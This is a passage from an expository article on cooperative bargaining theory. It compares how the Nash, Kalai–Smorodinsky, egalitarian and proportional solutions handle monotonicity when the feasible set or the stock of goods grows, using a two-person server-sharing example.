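| Rectangle | $(0.1,1) \to (1,1)$ | $1 \to 0.556$ | $1 \to 0.526$ |
| Server (party 2 is Bob) | $(6,6) \to (12,6)$ | $4 \to 3$ | $4 \to 3$ |

Bob does no better than before, because the two solutions agree on both servers. The set of feasible utilities is symmetric between Alice and Bob for the original server and is a triangle for the enlarged one.

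Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the parties' gains are always in the same ratio as their highest possible gains, and enlarging the set of possible agreements never makes both parties worse off. So a party can lose only if its highest possible gain grows by a smaller percentage than the other's. If both grow by the same percentage, neither party loses.

Whether the party at risk does lose depends on how much the frontier rises. Suppose disagreement gives both parties 0, party 2's maximum stays at $a_2$, and party 1's maximum $a_1$ grows. As before, let the frontier be $y = g(x,t)$, where $t$ increases as the set grows. The agreement gives both parties the same fraction $\tau$ of their maxima, so $g(\tau a_1, t) = \tau a_2$. Differentiating this gives

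$$\big(a_2 + |g_x|\,a_1\big)\,\frac{d\tau}{dt} = g_t - |g_x|\,x\,\frac{1}{a_1}\frac{da_1}{dt}.$$

Party 2 loses when the right-hand side is negative. If party 1's maximum grows by 1%, party 2 loses unless the frontier at the old agreement rises by at least as much as party 2 would have to give up to raise party 1's payoff by 1%.

Unlike the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not depend on the slope of the frontier itself, but it does depend on the parties' best points, which may be far from anything they would ever agree on. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* describes a class of solutions with the Nash solution at one extreme and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution at the other.

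With two parties, the worst-case loss is half, the same as under the Nash solution. The midpoint between the two parties' best points gives each party half of its highest possible gain. This midpoint is feasible because the set is convex, and it lies on the line towards the ideal point, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party at least that much. With a rectangle of width 0.01, party 2 ends up with 0.503.

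Some of these losses follow from the intuition that motivates the solution, Luce and Raiffa's complaint about lopsided contractions. Driesen (2016) shares this intuition in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* and gives a similar example, in which the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is cut off at a height of $\tfrac12$. The cut moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, so party 2 gets less, as the intuition requires.

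If the parties start with the truncated triangle and the missing options then become available, Party 1's payoff falls from $\tfrac23$ to $\tfrac12$ even though the feasible set has grown.

Any efficient solution has the same problem if it gives party 2 less than half in the truncated triangle. It must then give party 1 more than half, so party 1 loses when the full triangle becomes available and the parties split it equally. Anyone who accepts Luce and Raiffa's complaint about this example therefore has to accept that a party sometimes loses when the set grows.

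This weakens the case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which depends heavily on monotonicity. Thomson, quoted in the blog post *Bargaining Solutions* (2011), writes that the solution is an important challenger to Nash's mainly because of its monotonicity properties. He adds that the "man on the street" readily understands and endorses axioms of this kind. But the principle most people would endorse is probably that nobody should lose when there is more to share, which is much stronger than individual monotonicity.

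Individual monotonicity is especially weak when the parties divide goods. If either party could in principle receive the whole stock, each party's maximum is its utility from having all of it. Adding a good that both parties want then raises both maxima, so individual monotonicity doesn't rule out a loss for either party.

### Three or more parties

Roth proved that with three or more parties, no efficient, symmetric solution satisfies even restricted monotonicity. The proof does not assume scale invariance, so the result also holds for solutions that compare the parties' utilities.

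We can illustrate the proof for three parties with three friends choosing between two films. Each friend gets a utility of 1 from a film they like and 0 from one they dislike, and they all get 0 if they cannot agree. Friend 1 dislikes only film A, friend 2 dislikes only film B, and friend 3 likes both. Film A therefore gives the friends utilities of $(0,1,1)$, and film B gives them $(1,0,1)$. Every efficient agreement is one of these films or a lottery between them, so friend 3 always gets 1.

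The cinema then adds film C, which only friend 3 dislikes, so it gives $(1,1,0)$. The feasible set now contains all combinations of utilities between 0 and 1 that sum to at most 2. This set is symmetric in the three friends, so symmetry and efficiency require that each gets $\tfrac23$, for example by drawing one of the three films at random. The ideal point is $(1,1,1)$ before and after, so restricted monotonicity requires that nobody lose, but friend 3's utility falls from 1 to $\tfrac23$.

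With $n$ parties, the same construction forces party 3 down from 1 to $(n-1)/n$.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still satisfies restricted monotonicity here, so it must fail efficiency. With films A and B showing, it must give the friends equal payoffs, because each could get at most 1. Friends 1 and 2 can each get $\tfrac12$ from a coin toss, but they cannot both get more. Friend 3 must therefore also get $\tfrac12$, perhaps by staying at home half the time, even though this benefits nobody.

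The earlier proof of efficiency does not work here. With two parties, adding a small chance of one party's best point could turn an improvement for the other into an improvement for both. Here, using friend 3's spare utility to help friend 1 requires making film B more likely, which hurts friend 2.

If the friends cannot throw utility away, the result is even worse. Friend 3 likes both films, so friend 3's payoff always equals the sum of the other two. The only feasible point with equal payoffs is then $(0,0,0)$, so the solution selects not going to the cinema.

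One way to avoid the loss is to allow free disposal and accept weak efficiency. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives each friend $\tfrac12$ before film C arrives and $\tfrac23$ afterwards, so everyone gains. However, it achieves this by first denying friend 3 something they could have had without making the others worse off.

The conflict also disappears if a party with utility to spare can always transfer some of it to the others. If friend 3 could share the extra enjoyment by paying the other two, any agreement that left friend 3 with spare utility could be improved for everyone. Every weakly efficient agreement is then efficient, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is efficient for any number of parties.

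Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, keeps full efficiency and weakens monotonicity instead. We again rescale utilities so that disagreement gives everyone 0 and each party's maximum is 1. The solution makes the lowest payoff as high as possible. Among the agreements that do this, it then makes the second-lowest payoff as high as possible, and so on.

With films A and B, Imai's solution gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$, so friend 3 no longer has to stay at home. When film C becomes available, everyone gets $\tfrac23$, and friend 3 loses a third of their utility. By Roth's theorem, any efficient and symmetric solution must allow a loss like this.

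Imai's version of individual monotonicity permits this loss. As Driesen states it, the axiom protects party $i$ only if the enlargement does not change which combinations of utilities the other parties can reach. With two parties, this only requires the other party's maximum to stay the same, but with three it is much stricter. Before film C arrived, friends 1 and 2 could each get 1, but not both at once. Film C made that possible, so the axiom does not protect friend 3. Imai proves that only this solution satisfies the weaker axiom together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a form of independence that applies only when the ideal point stays the same.

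Friend 3's loss seems easier to accept than the waste. Friend 3 did so well at first only because they disliked neither film on offer, so they didn't have to accommodate any competing interest from the others.

### Giving up symmetry

Symmetry may also be too strong a requirement. Driesen does not impose it, because real bargaining procedures often treat the parties differently. *Characterization of all individually monotonic bargaining solutions* (Peters and Tijs, 1985) describes every two-party solution that satisfies the remaining axioms and gives nobody less than they would get if the parties failed to agree.

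After rescaling, every feasible set contains the line from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, so its efficient points lie in the triangle with corners $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Each solution corresponds to a curve in this triangle that starts on that line, ends at $(1,1)$ and never moves down or to the left. The agreement is the efficient point on the curve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution corresponds to the straight line from $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to $(1,1)$.

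A curve closer to $(0,1)$ favours party 2. For example, the straight line from $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ to $(1,1)$ gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ in the smaller set of the 1975 example and $(0.625, 0.8125)$ in the larger one. Both parties must gain when the ideal point stays the same, because the solution moves up the same curve.

Favouring party 2 in this way does not generally protect it from a loss in the rectangle example. Before the enlargement, efficiency requires every solution in the class to give $(0.1, 1)$. Party 2 keeps its payoff of 1 afterwards only if the curve reaches a height of 1 by $x = 0.1$. The line from $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ reaches that height only at $x = 1$, so party 2's payoff falls to about 0.69.

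### Monotonicity in the disagreement point

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can also be characterized without any axiom about growing feasible sets. Rachmilevitch (2010), in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, keeps the feasible set fixed and varies the payoffs the parties get if talks fail. His axiom requires that if one party's disagreement payoff rises and the other's stays the same, the first party's payoff in the agreement strictly rises. It applies only when the ideal point is out of reach, since otherwise both parties already have their maximum. He combines it with weak efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and the restricted independence axiom that Imai also uses.

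The Nash solution satisfies only the weaker requirement that a party must not lose when its disagreement payoff rises. In the smaller set of the 1975 example, raising party 2's disagreement payoff from 0 to 0.1 leaves the Nash solution at the corner $(0.75, 0.75)$, so party 2 gains nothing from its better fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about $(0.712, 0.763)$.

The proof needs the strict version of the axiom. Suppose some other solution satisfies the axioms but gives party 2 more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. By restricted independence, we can trim the feasible set to a quadrilateral whose corners are the disagreement point, the two parties' best points and the other solution's agreement. We then raise party 2's disagreement payoff until the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of the quadrilateral is that same agreement. The part of the quadrilateral that both parties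 prefer to the new disagreement point becomes symmetric after rescaling, so the other solution must still pick that agreement. Raising party 2's disagreement payoff has therefore not raised its payoff from the agreement, which contradicts the strict axiom.

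## Which solutions let nobody lose, and what do they give up?

Under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, Bob loses a task when the server gets more processor time. No solution that satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance can also satisfy strong monotonicity, so another solution of this kind would not help him.

The proof uses only triangles. Suppose both parties get 0 if they disagree, and start with the triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. By symmetry and weak efficiency, each party gets $\tfrac12$. If we double party 1's utility, the outer corners become $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and by scale invariance the agreement becomes $(1, \tfrac12)$. If we double party 2's utility instead, the outer corners become $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and the agreement becomes $(\tfrac12, 1)$.

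Now let the feasible set be the overlap of the two stretched triangles. Party 2 gets $\tfrac12$ in the triangle that favours party 1, so by strong monotonicity it can get at most $\tfrac12$ in the overlap. The other triangle limits party 1 to $\tfrac12$ in the same way. But $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ lies in both triangles and gives both parties more, which contradicts weak efficiency.

Multiplying by six turns the overlap into the feasible set of Alice and Bob's original server, and the triangle that favours party 1 into the feasible set after the gift of processor time. Weak efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance therefore determine the agreement both before and after the gift, and any solution that satisfies them gives Bob one task fewer after it.

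Any three of the four axioms are compatible:

| Axiom given up | A solution that satisfies the other three | Tasks before the gift | Tasks after the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | $(4, 4)$ | $(6, 3)$ |
| Symmetry | Alice dictates | $(6, 0)$ | $(12, 0)$ |
| Weak efficiency | A coin toss decides who dictates | $(3, 3)$ | $(6, 3)$ |
| Scale invariance | Egalitarian | $(4, 4)$ | $(4, 4)$ |

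### Giving up symmetry or weak efficiency

A dictatorial solution gives one party its highest possible utility and leaves everyone else at their disagreement utilities. Nobody loses when the feasible set grows, because the dictator's maximum cannot fall and the others' utilities stay the same. *Implementability and the Axioms of Bargaining Theory* (Mizukami and Wakayama, 2007) gives a short proof of Roemer's theorem that, for two parties, only dictatorial solutions combine efficiency, scale invariance and strong monotonicity.

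Suppose a solution gives $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ in the original triangle, with $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. In the overlap of the stretched triangles, the parties can get at most $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$, which again lies strictly inside the overlap. So one party must get everything in the original triangle and, by scale invariance, in every other triangle. Every feasible set contains the triangle formed by the disagreement point and the parties' best points, so by strong monotonicity the same party always gets its maximum.

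Mizukami and Wakayama also connect these axioms to incentives. They consider an arbitrator who uses a bargaining solution to divide a good between two people without knowing their attitudes to risk. For each person to have a strategy that is best whatever the other does, the solution must either be dictatorial or simply recommend disagreement.

Giving up weak efficiency is less drastic. If a coin toss decides who dictates, each party's expected gain is half of its maximum. This solution treats the parties symmetrically and does not depend on their units. Nobody loses when the feasible set grows, because neither maximum can fall. However, Alice and Bob get only 3 tasks each from the original server, which could run 4 each. Because Bob starts with 3 tasks rather than 4, the gift does not leave him with fewer.

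The coin toss violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Requiring that axiom as well leaves no useful solution. *Cooperative bargaining* (2013) proves that the only solution satisfying it along with symmetry, scale invariance and even just restricted monotonicity is the one that always picks disagreement.

### Kalai's theorem

The remaining option is to give up scale invariance, as the egalitarian solution does. This solution satisfies strong monotonicity, since a larger feasible set still contains every point of equal gains that the smaller one did. A result in Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) implies that no other symmetric and weakly efficient solution satisfies it. Kıbrıs's version of the theorem also assumes translation invariance, which means that adding a constant to one party's utilities adds the same constant to its payoff from the agreement.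 This keeps the part of scale invariance that concerns the zero of each party's utility and drops the part that concerns the unit.

To prove the theorem for two parties, we use translation invariance to move the disagreement point to $(0,0)$. Let $F$ be any solution that satisfies the axioms, and let $(e,e)$ be the egalitarian solution of $S$. By free disposal, $S$ contains the square with opposite corners at $(0,0)$ and $(e,e)$. The square is symmetric, and $(e,e)$ is its only weakly efficient point with equal payoffs, so $F$ selects $(e,e)$ from the square. Since $S$ contains the square, strong monotonicity implies that $F$ gives each party at least $e$ in $S$. If $(e,e)$ is efficient in $S$, neither party can get more than $e$ while the other gets at least $e$, so $F(S) = (e,e)$.

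If $(e,e)$ is only weakly efficient, the proof needs one more step. Suppose $S$ is the rectangle with opposite corners at $(0,0)$ and $(0.1, 1)$. It contains a square with sides of length 0.1, so each party gets at least 0.1, but party 2 might get more. Enlarge the rectangle just enough to include $(0.1+\delta,\, 0.1+\delta)$ for a small $\delta > 0$. This point is efficient in the larger set, so by the first part of the proof it is the agreement there. Strong monotonicity then implies that party 2 gets at most $0.1+\delta$ in the original rectangle. Since $\delta$ can be as small as we like, party 2 gets exactly 0.1.

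Without symmetry, the gains need not be equal, but they must be in a fixed ratio. A *proportional solution* uses a list $p$ of positive numbers, one for each party, and picks

$$P(S,d) = d + t^*p, \quad t^* = \text{the largest } t \text{ for which the point lies in } S.$$

The egalitarian solution is the case $p = (1, \dots, 1)$. Kalai derived this family by assuming weak efficiency, strong monotonicity, homogeneity, and that everyone gains something from an agreement. Homogeneity means that multiplying everyone's utility gains by the same number multiplies the agreed gains by that number. He also derived the family from an axiom about negotiating in stages.

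The overlap argument works here too. Suppose a solution gives gains in different ratios in two feasible sets, $S$ and $T$. By homogeneity, we can scale one set until party 1 gets more in $T$ and party 2 gets more in $S$. In the overlap of $S$ and $T$, strong monotonicity limits party 1 to its payoff in $S$ and party 2 to its payoff in $T$. If neither frontier has an edge parallel to an axis, both parties could do better, which contradicts weak efficiency. If a frontier has such edges, we can place the feasible set between slightly smaller and slightly larger sets whose frontiers have none.

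Roth (1979), in *Proportional Solutions to the Bargaining Problem*, obtained the same family from different axioms. According to Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, Roth's result replaces strong monotonicity with individual monotonicity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also needs continuity, meaning that small changes in the feasible set cause only small changes in the agreement. Carvalho shows that continuity follows from the other axioms if no frontier has an edge parallel to an axis, but not in general.

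In his counterexample, party 2 gets 0.8 for each unit party 1 gets if that ratio is possible with party 1 at its maximum, and 0.5 otherwise. A square with sides of length 1 then gives $(1, 0.8)$. If we move its lower right corner from $(1,0)$ to $(1.01, 0)$, party 1 can reach its new maximum only if party 2 gets nothing. The ratio therefore drops to 0.5 and the solution becomes about $(1.005, 0.502)$, so party 2 loses more than a third of its utility after a tiny enlargement.

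Kalai's theorem holds for any number of parties, with a cube or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the square. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the egalitarian solution to games in which smaller groups can also cooperate on their own, and showed that, given some other weak axioms, only solutions of this type are monotonic. By contrast, Rachmilevitch's defence of the Nash solution works only for two parties. With three or more, an enlargement can, under the Nash solution, lower the sum of utilities without helping the worst-off party, or hurt the worst-off party without raising the sum.

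### Who sets the common scale?

A proportional solution is the egalitarian solution with different units. If party 1 gains twice as much as party 2, we can halve party 1's utility numbers, and the gains become equal. Choosing $p$ therefore means choosing an exchange rate between the parties' utilities, and every such rate satisfies strong monotonicity.

Suppose Alice and Bob get the same utility from each task. The egalitarian solution then gives them 4 tasks each both before and after the gift, so the extra processor time goes unused. If each of Bob's tasks is instead worth twice as much as one of Alice's, Alice must run twice as many tasks as Bob for their gains to be equal. The solution is then $(4.8, 2.4)$ before the gift and $(6, 3)$ afterwards, so both gain. Nobody loses from the gift under either way of comparing their utilities, but Bob would prefer the first because it gives him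 more tasks.

*Disagreement point monotonicity* argues that accepting the egalitarian solution means accepting comparisons of utility between people, even if the axioms don't mention them. Kalai's axioms for the proportional solutions don't mention such comparisons, but every solution that satisfies them has a fixed exchange rate between people's utilities.

Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, concludes that the egalitarian solution is hard to justify on behavioural grounds and that strong monotonicity is too strong. This is a serious objection to using the solution to predict agreements, because bargainers' choices between lotteries do not reveal a common scale for comparing their gains. The objection is weaker when an arbitrator has good reasons to compare the parties in money, completed tasks or years of healthy life.

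Even if an arbitrator has the right scale for comparing gains, keeping them equal may mean giving up a large gain for one party to avoid a small loss for the other. In a triangle with corners $(0,0)$, $(100,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the egalitarian solution gives each party about 0.99. If party 2 gave up 1% of its gain, party 1's gain would double, but the solution requires equal gains. Any other fixed ratio has the same problem in other triangles.

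The arbitrator must also know the disagreement payoffs, which are what the parties would get without an agreement, because gains are measured from them. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies the division of a surplus when only the parties know these payoffs. If every combination of disagreement payoffs is possible, no mechanism is both efficient and egalitarian. To equalize gains, a mechanism must give a party more when its disagreement payoff is higher, but a party's expected payoff cannot depend on its own disagreement payoff if the mechanism is efficient.

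### Fixing the scale in advance

One reply is to measure each party's gain as a fraction of what it would gain from the best outcome it could conceivably have. We fix this benchmark in advance. If $b_i$ is party $i$'s utility at its benchmark, equalizing these fractions gives the proportional solution with $p = b - d$. Nobody loses when the feasible set grows, because $p$ stays the same.

The agreement also no longer depends on anyone's choice of units, since changing a party's unit rescales its benchmark utility too. This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the solution now depends on $b$ as well as $S$ and $d$. When we double party 1's utility in the proof, we also double $b_1$. The two stretched triangles then have different benchmarks, so we cannot use strong monotonicity to compare both of them with their overlap.

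The benchmark must not be the best outcome that is currently feasible. Normalising by that gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and the gift then doubles Alice's benchmark but not Bob's:

| Benchmarks (Alice, Bob) | Tasks before the gift | Tasks after the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $(12, 12)$ | $(4, 4)$ | $(4, 4)$ |
| Fixed at $(12, 6)$ | $(4.8, 2.4)$ | $(6, 3)$ |
| Current best, $(6, 6)$ and then $(12, 6)$ | $(4, 4)$ | $(6, 3)$ |

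Bob loses only in the last row, where the gift changes the exchange rate between his utility and Alice's.

Parties who use a fixed benchmark can disagree about which one to choose. Bob wants $(12,12)$, which might describe the largest server on the market, and Alice wants $(12,6)$. The method also assumes that going from disagreement to the benchmark is worth the same to everyone, even if one person would barely notice the difference and another's livelihood depends on it. *Fair Utilitarianism* remarks that proposals to scale utilities between 0 and 1 have been criticized almost as often as they have been made.

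*Bargaining with nonanonymous disagreement* makes strong monotonicity and scale invariance compatible by letting the payoffs from a breakdown depend on who caused it. If a party gets more when the other side walks out than when it walks out itself, the difference can serve as its unit of utility. This unit does not change when new agreements become possible.

### Waste, and the lexicographic repair

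The egalitarian solution gives $(0.1, 0.1)$ in the rectangle with corner $(0.1, 1)$, although party 2 could have 1 without party 1 getting less. If Alice's tasks needed only processor time and Bob's needed only memory, the server's feasible set would be a rectangle like this, and the egalitarian solution could leave most of the memory idle to keep Bob's utility equal to Alice's.

Strong monotonicity makes some waste of this kind unavoidable, even if we give up every other axiom. Suppose one rectangle has its corner at $(0.1, 1)$ and another at $(1, 0.1)$. A fully efficient solution gives both parties their maximum in each rectangle. The smallest convex set that contains both rectangles must then give each party at least 1 by strong monotonicity, but $(1,1)$ is not feasible there.

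This also rules out serial dictatorship, in which party 1 takes its best outcome and party 2 then takes the best of what is left. It gives $(0.1, 1)$ in the first rectangle, but if $(1,0)$ becomes available, party 1 takes that and party 2's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Kıbrıs nevertheless lists serial dictatorship among the strongly monotonic solutions.

As with the three friends, the waste disappears if a party with utility to spare can always pass some of it on. The frontier then has no edges parallel to an axis, which Carvalho considers the natural case when everyone prefers more of the good. So waste is a problem mainly when one party's share contains things useless to the others.

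We can also remove the waste by applying Imai's lexicographic method to utilities on the common scale instead of normalised ones. This lexicographic egalitarian solution is fully efficient, so it cannot be strongly monotonic. It gives $(0.1, 1)$ in the rectangle. When the set grows to include $(1,0)$, party 2 loses nearly half its utility, the same loss as under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The lowest payoff in the group still never falls when the feasible set grows, so a party can lose only what it had above that level. *The lexicographic egalitarian solution* (1988) characterises the solution by full efficiency, equal treatment of the parties and a restricted monotonicity axiom for additional resources. *Lexicographic monotone path solutions* (1989) requires monotonicity only when the agreement is in the interior of the efficient frontier. The agreement $(0.1, 1)$ is not in the interior,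 because it is the only efficient point of the rectangle.

### Adding utilities instead

Once we have a common scale, we could also maximise the sum of utilities. This rule violates strong monotonicity and puts no useful limit on losses. If each task is worth 1 to whoever runs it, the largest total on the original server is 8 tasks, 4 for each person. After the gift of processor time, memory is the only limit, and each of Bob's tasks uses as much of it as two of Alice's. The largest total is then 12 tasks, all of them Alice's, so Bob goes from 4 tasks to none.

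Normalising utilities before adding them does not prevent losses. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, scale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then add. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) applies a similar method to bargaining, with each party's highest feasible utility set to 1. In Kalai and Smorodinsky's 1975 example, both parties' utilities already run from 0 to 1, before and after the enlargement. The sum is largest at $(0.75, 0.75)$ in the smaller set and at $(1, 0.7)$ in the larger one, so party 2 loses the same amount as under the Nash solution. Since the scale is the same in both sets, normalising against a fixed benchmark would not have protected party 2 either.

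## What changes when goods rather than utilities are divided?

Strong monotonicity applies to every enlargement of the feasible set, but adding goods can produce only some of these enlargements. In the 1975 example, the pivoting edge and the rectangle, the set grows while party 2's highest possible utility stays the same. This cannot happen when the parties are dividing money and both always want more of it, because an extra dollar raises the utility each would get from taking everything.

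Chun and Thomson (1988), in *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics*, showed that when two parties divide one good, neither loses from an increase in the stock under the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but that someone can lose under either solution when there are two or more goods. They also found that the Perles–Maschler solution, which is also efficient, symmetric and scale invariant, can hurt a party even when there is only one good.

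### One good

Suppose $n$ parties divide an amount $m$ of a single good. Party $i$ receives $x_i$ and has utility $u_i(x_i)$, with $u_i(0) = 0$. If the parties don't reach an agreement, nobody gets anything. Each $u_i$ is smooth, increasing and concave, so an extra unit never adds more utility than the one before it.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the utilities, or equivalently $\sum_i \log u_i(x_i)$, subject to $\sum_i x_i = m$. Everyone gets a positive amount, since the product would otherwise be zero. At the maximum, moving a little of the good from one party to another cannot help, so there is a number $\lambda$ with

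$$\frac{u_i'(x_i)}{u_i(x_i)} = \lambda \quad \text{for every party } i.$$

The ratio on the left is the proportional increase in party $i$'s utility from a little more of the good. It falls as $x_i$ rises, because $u_i'$ does not increase and $u_i$ does. If $m$ grows, at least one party must receive more. That party's ratio falls, so $\lambda$ is now lower, and every other party's ratio can match it only if that party receives more too. All shares therefore rise together, however many parties there are. (If the utility functions have kinks, some shares may stay the same, but none falls.)

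The increases can be very unequal. If Alice's utility is $x$ and Bob's is $\sqrt{x}$, Alice gets two thirds of the stock, whatever its size. If Bob's utility is instead $1 - e^{-x}$, which levels off quickly, he gets about 4.6 units out of 100 and about 6.9 out of 1,000.

We can check this against the earlier condition for a loss under the Nash solution, which compared how much an enlargement flattens the frontier with how much it raises it. Extra money does flatten the frontier, because party 2's marginal utility falls. But falling marginal utility also makes the frontier curve, and curvature protects party 2. Writing $A_i = |u_i''|/u_i'$, the condition for party 2 to lose becomes

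$$\frac{u_1}{u_1'}\,A_2 > 1 + \frac{u_1}{u_1'}\,(A_1 + A_2),$$

which can never hold.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs a different argument. Suppose the stock grows and party 1 loses. Party 2 then gets at least the whole increase. Because party 2's utility is concave, adding the increase to its original share raises its utility by at least as much as adding it to the entire original stock would. Party 2 therefore gets at least as large a fraction of its maximum utility as before. Party 1 gets a smaller fraction, because its utility has fallen and its maximum has not. But the solution gives both parties the same fraction, so party 1 cannot have lost.

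This argument fails with three parties, because the other two may split the increase. Suppose party 1's utility from $x$ units is $x$ up to 1.2 units, after which party 1 wants no more. Parties 2 and 3 each have utility $10x$ up to one unit and $9 + x$ beyond that.

| Stock | Shares | Fraction of maximum utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $(1,\ 1,\ 1)$ | $\tfrac56$ |
| 7.2 | $(0.9,\ 3.15,\ 3.15)$ | $\tfrac34$ |

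Party 1 gets less even though the stock more than doubles. Parties 2 and 3 could each have received the whole increase, so their maximum utilities rise faster than the utilities they actually get. The solution gives every party the same fraction of its maximum, so party 1's fraction falls with theirs. The Nash solution would not make party 1 worse off.

Maximising the sum of utilities also lets everyone gain when there is one good and utilities are strictly concave. The condition is then $u_i'(x_i) = \lambda$, and the same reasoning applies. Without concavity, an increase in the good can leave someone with nothing. If Alice's utility is $x^2$ and Bob's is $x$, the sum is largest when Bob gets everything if there is less than one unit, and when Alice gets everything if there is more. Bob therefore loses his whole share when the amount rises past one unit.

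### What data on divisions can reveal

Several solutions make all shares rise together, so an observer who sees only the divisions may be unable to tell the solutions apart. Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, consider an observer who knows how much money a group divided on several occasions and how much each member got, but not the members' utility functions. If the members fail to agree, they all get nothing. They compare three theories, in which the group maximises the product of utilities, the sum of utilities, or the utility of the worst-off member.

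All three theories have the same testable implications. Whenever one party's amount is higher on one occasion than on another, so is everyone else's, and nobody gets zero unless everyone does. Conversely, any finite set of data with these properties fits all three theories, even with the same utility functions. The proof constructs utility functions that give all parties equal utility and equal marginal utility at every observed division. A finite number of observations leaves enough freedom to do this. Equal marginal utilities maximise the sum of utilities, equal utilities make the worst-off party as well off as possible, and together they make the ratios $u_i'/u_i$ equal, which is the Nash condition.

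Observing that a union and an employer both get more whenever there is more to divide does not favour Nash bargaining over its two rivals, while a single case in which one of them gets less counts against all three theories. This result requires smooth, strictly concave utilities with infinite marginal utility at zero. If linear utilities are allowed, the theory that the group maximises total utility fits any data, because every division of a given amount can give the same total.

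Observed changes in the disagreement point can make a theory easier to test. Suppose both parties have the same utility function and always gain equally. Then they cannot move from 0 and 7 to 5 and 8 on one occasion and from 1 and 3 to 2 and 8 on another. The first party would gain more on the first occasion, since going from 0 to 5 includes going from 1 to 2, while the second party would gain more on the second, since going from 3 to 8 includes going from 7 to 8.

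### Two goods

The server example, from Moulin, shows how a second good changes the argument. With $r$ units of memory and $c$ units of processor time, Alice can run $\min(r, c/2)$ tasks and Bob $\min(r/2, c)$. The two goods are *perfect complements* for each of them, meaning they are useful only in fixed proportions.

When there are 12 units each of memory and processor time, Alice runs her 4 tasks on 4 units of memory and 8 of processor time, and Bob runs his 4 on 8 units of memory and 4 of processor time. More memory would be useless to Alice because she has no spare processor time. With 12 more units of processor time, she can use every extra unit of memory to run another task. At the old division of memory, another unit would now increase her task count by a quarter and Bob's by an eighth, and these are the ratios $u_i'/u_i$ for memory. The Nash solution moves memory from Bob to Alice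 until the ratios are equal, which happens when each has 6 units. Alice then runs 6 tasks and Bob runs 3.

With one good, giving someone more of it can only lower their ratio. Here the extra processor time raised Alice's ratio for memory from zero to a quarter and left Bob's unchanged, which strengthened her claim to the memory. If utilities were additive, processor time would not make memory more valuable to her, and the Nash solution would not hurt Bob.

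The size of the gift matters in a different way for each solution:

| Processor time | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Largest sum | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $(4, 4)$ | $(4, 4)$ | $(4, 4)$ | $(4, 4)$ |
| 15 | $(6, 3)$ | $(4.6, 3.7)$ | $(6, 3)$ | $(4, 4)$ |
| 18 | $(6, 3)$ | $(5.1, 3.4)$ | $(8, 2)$ | $(4, 4)$ |
| 24 | $(6, 3)$ | $(6, 3)$ | $(12, 0)$ | $(4, 4)$ |

Under the Nash solution, each of the first three extra units lets Alice run two thirds of a task more and Bob a third of a task less, and the other nine units go unused. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Bob loses with each of the twelve extra units, because each raises the number of tasks Alice could run alone. Under the rule that maximises the sum, Bob keeps losing memory until he has none.

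### Welfarism

*Welfarism* is the assumption that only the feasible set and the disagreement point matter. Yoshihara (2005), in *Solidarity and Cooperative Bargaining Solutions*, points out that under this assumption we cannot ask how unequal skills or new technology should affect the agreement.

Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, give an example with the same two feasible sets as the server, apart from a factor of six. Suppose Alice and Bob divide a tank of fuel, and each burns their share in their own generator to power tasks. With a fraction $x$ of the tank, Alice can run $6x$ tasks. Bob can run $12x$ tasks if $x$ is at most a third, and $3 + 3x$ if it is more. They can reach the same combinations of task counts as on the original server. Then Alice improves her generator, so that it powers $12x$ tasks, while Bob's wears out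 and powers only $6x$. The feasible combinations are now the same as on the enlarged server.

In both stories, the Nash solution moves from $(4,4)$ to $(6,3)$. With the server, Bob loses memory because the two of them received a gift. With the fuel, his share rises from a third of the tank to half, and he runs fewer tasks only because his generator is worse. Both changes violate strong monotonicity, but only the server story gives Bob much reason to complain about how the goods are divided. An equal split of the fuel also violates strong monotonicity, since Bob goes from 4.5 tasks to 3 with the same half tank.

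Welfarism can also rule out an equal split of the good because of symmetry. In another example of Chen and Maskin's, one person gets half of their utility from the first quarter of a good, and the other gets half of theirs from the last quarter. Every division gives utilities that add up to 1, so the feasible set is a symmetric triangle and Nash's symmetry axiom requires a utility of $\tfrac12$ each. To give them equal utilities, the division must give the first person a quarter of the good and the second person three quarters.

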